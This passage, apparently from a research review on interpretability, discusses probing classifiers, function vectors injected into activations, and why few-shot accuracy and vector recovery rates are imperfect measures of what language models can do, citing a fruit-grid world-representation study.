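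Fitting the same kind of classifier to word counts would be a useful check. If it also reached 90%, the separation in the 7B model's state could come from the words themselves and would require little understanding of subjectivity.

Models can also fail to use information they have just extracted from a prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed names of fruit on a grid and gave models a random walk between neighbouring fruits. The model had to work out the layout, infer a direction from a few pairs of fruits in the prompt, and name the fruit two steps away in that direction. Each demonstration was a complete solved problem of this kind, with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy the layout from it.

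Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, but a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without them. Matsutani and colleagues found that erasing the layout information from the activations harmed predictions more than erasing random directions did, and that this difference was larger in few-shot runs than in zero-shot runs. The demonstrations therefore mainly changed how the model used the layout. They also found that the layout information moved to different directions when they added demonstrations, but they didn't test whether an injected vector could produce the same change.

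### Low recovery and few-shot accuracy

A vector's failure is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Even if the model has the ability, a suitable vector may not exist, the extraction method may miss it, or the injection may not suit the model. In Gemma 3, for example, function vectors failed but soft head selection worked. In one of Nadaf's three cases where the lens worked but the vector didn't, Mistral's base model scored only 3% on word reversal with the vector, but the lens found the right first token often enough to pass the 10% threshold.

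Few-shot accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When GPT-J has to give the capitalised first letter of the last word in a list, a vector composed from those for simpler tasks gets 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for ten demonstrations. Even without a vector, the 7B Qwen model does better on Subj with 30 demonstrations than with 10.

High few-shot accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model had the ability before the prompt. In the regression experiment, 30 demonstrations lowered LLaMA's error because they contained information about $\mathbf{w}$ that its weights couldn't have held. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy can reflect both unused abilities and newly learned rules, so a recovery fraction of 60% doesn't mean that the model already had 60% of the ability.
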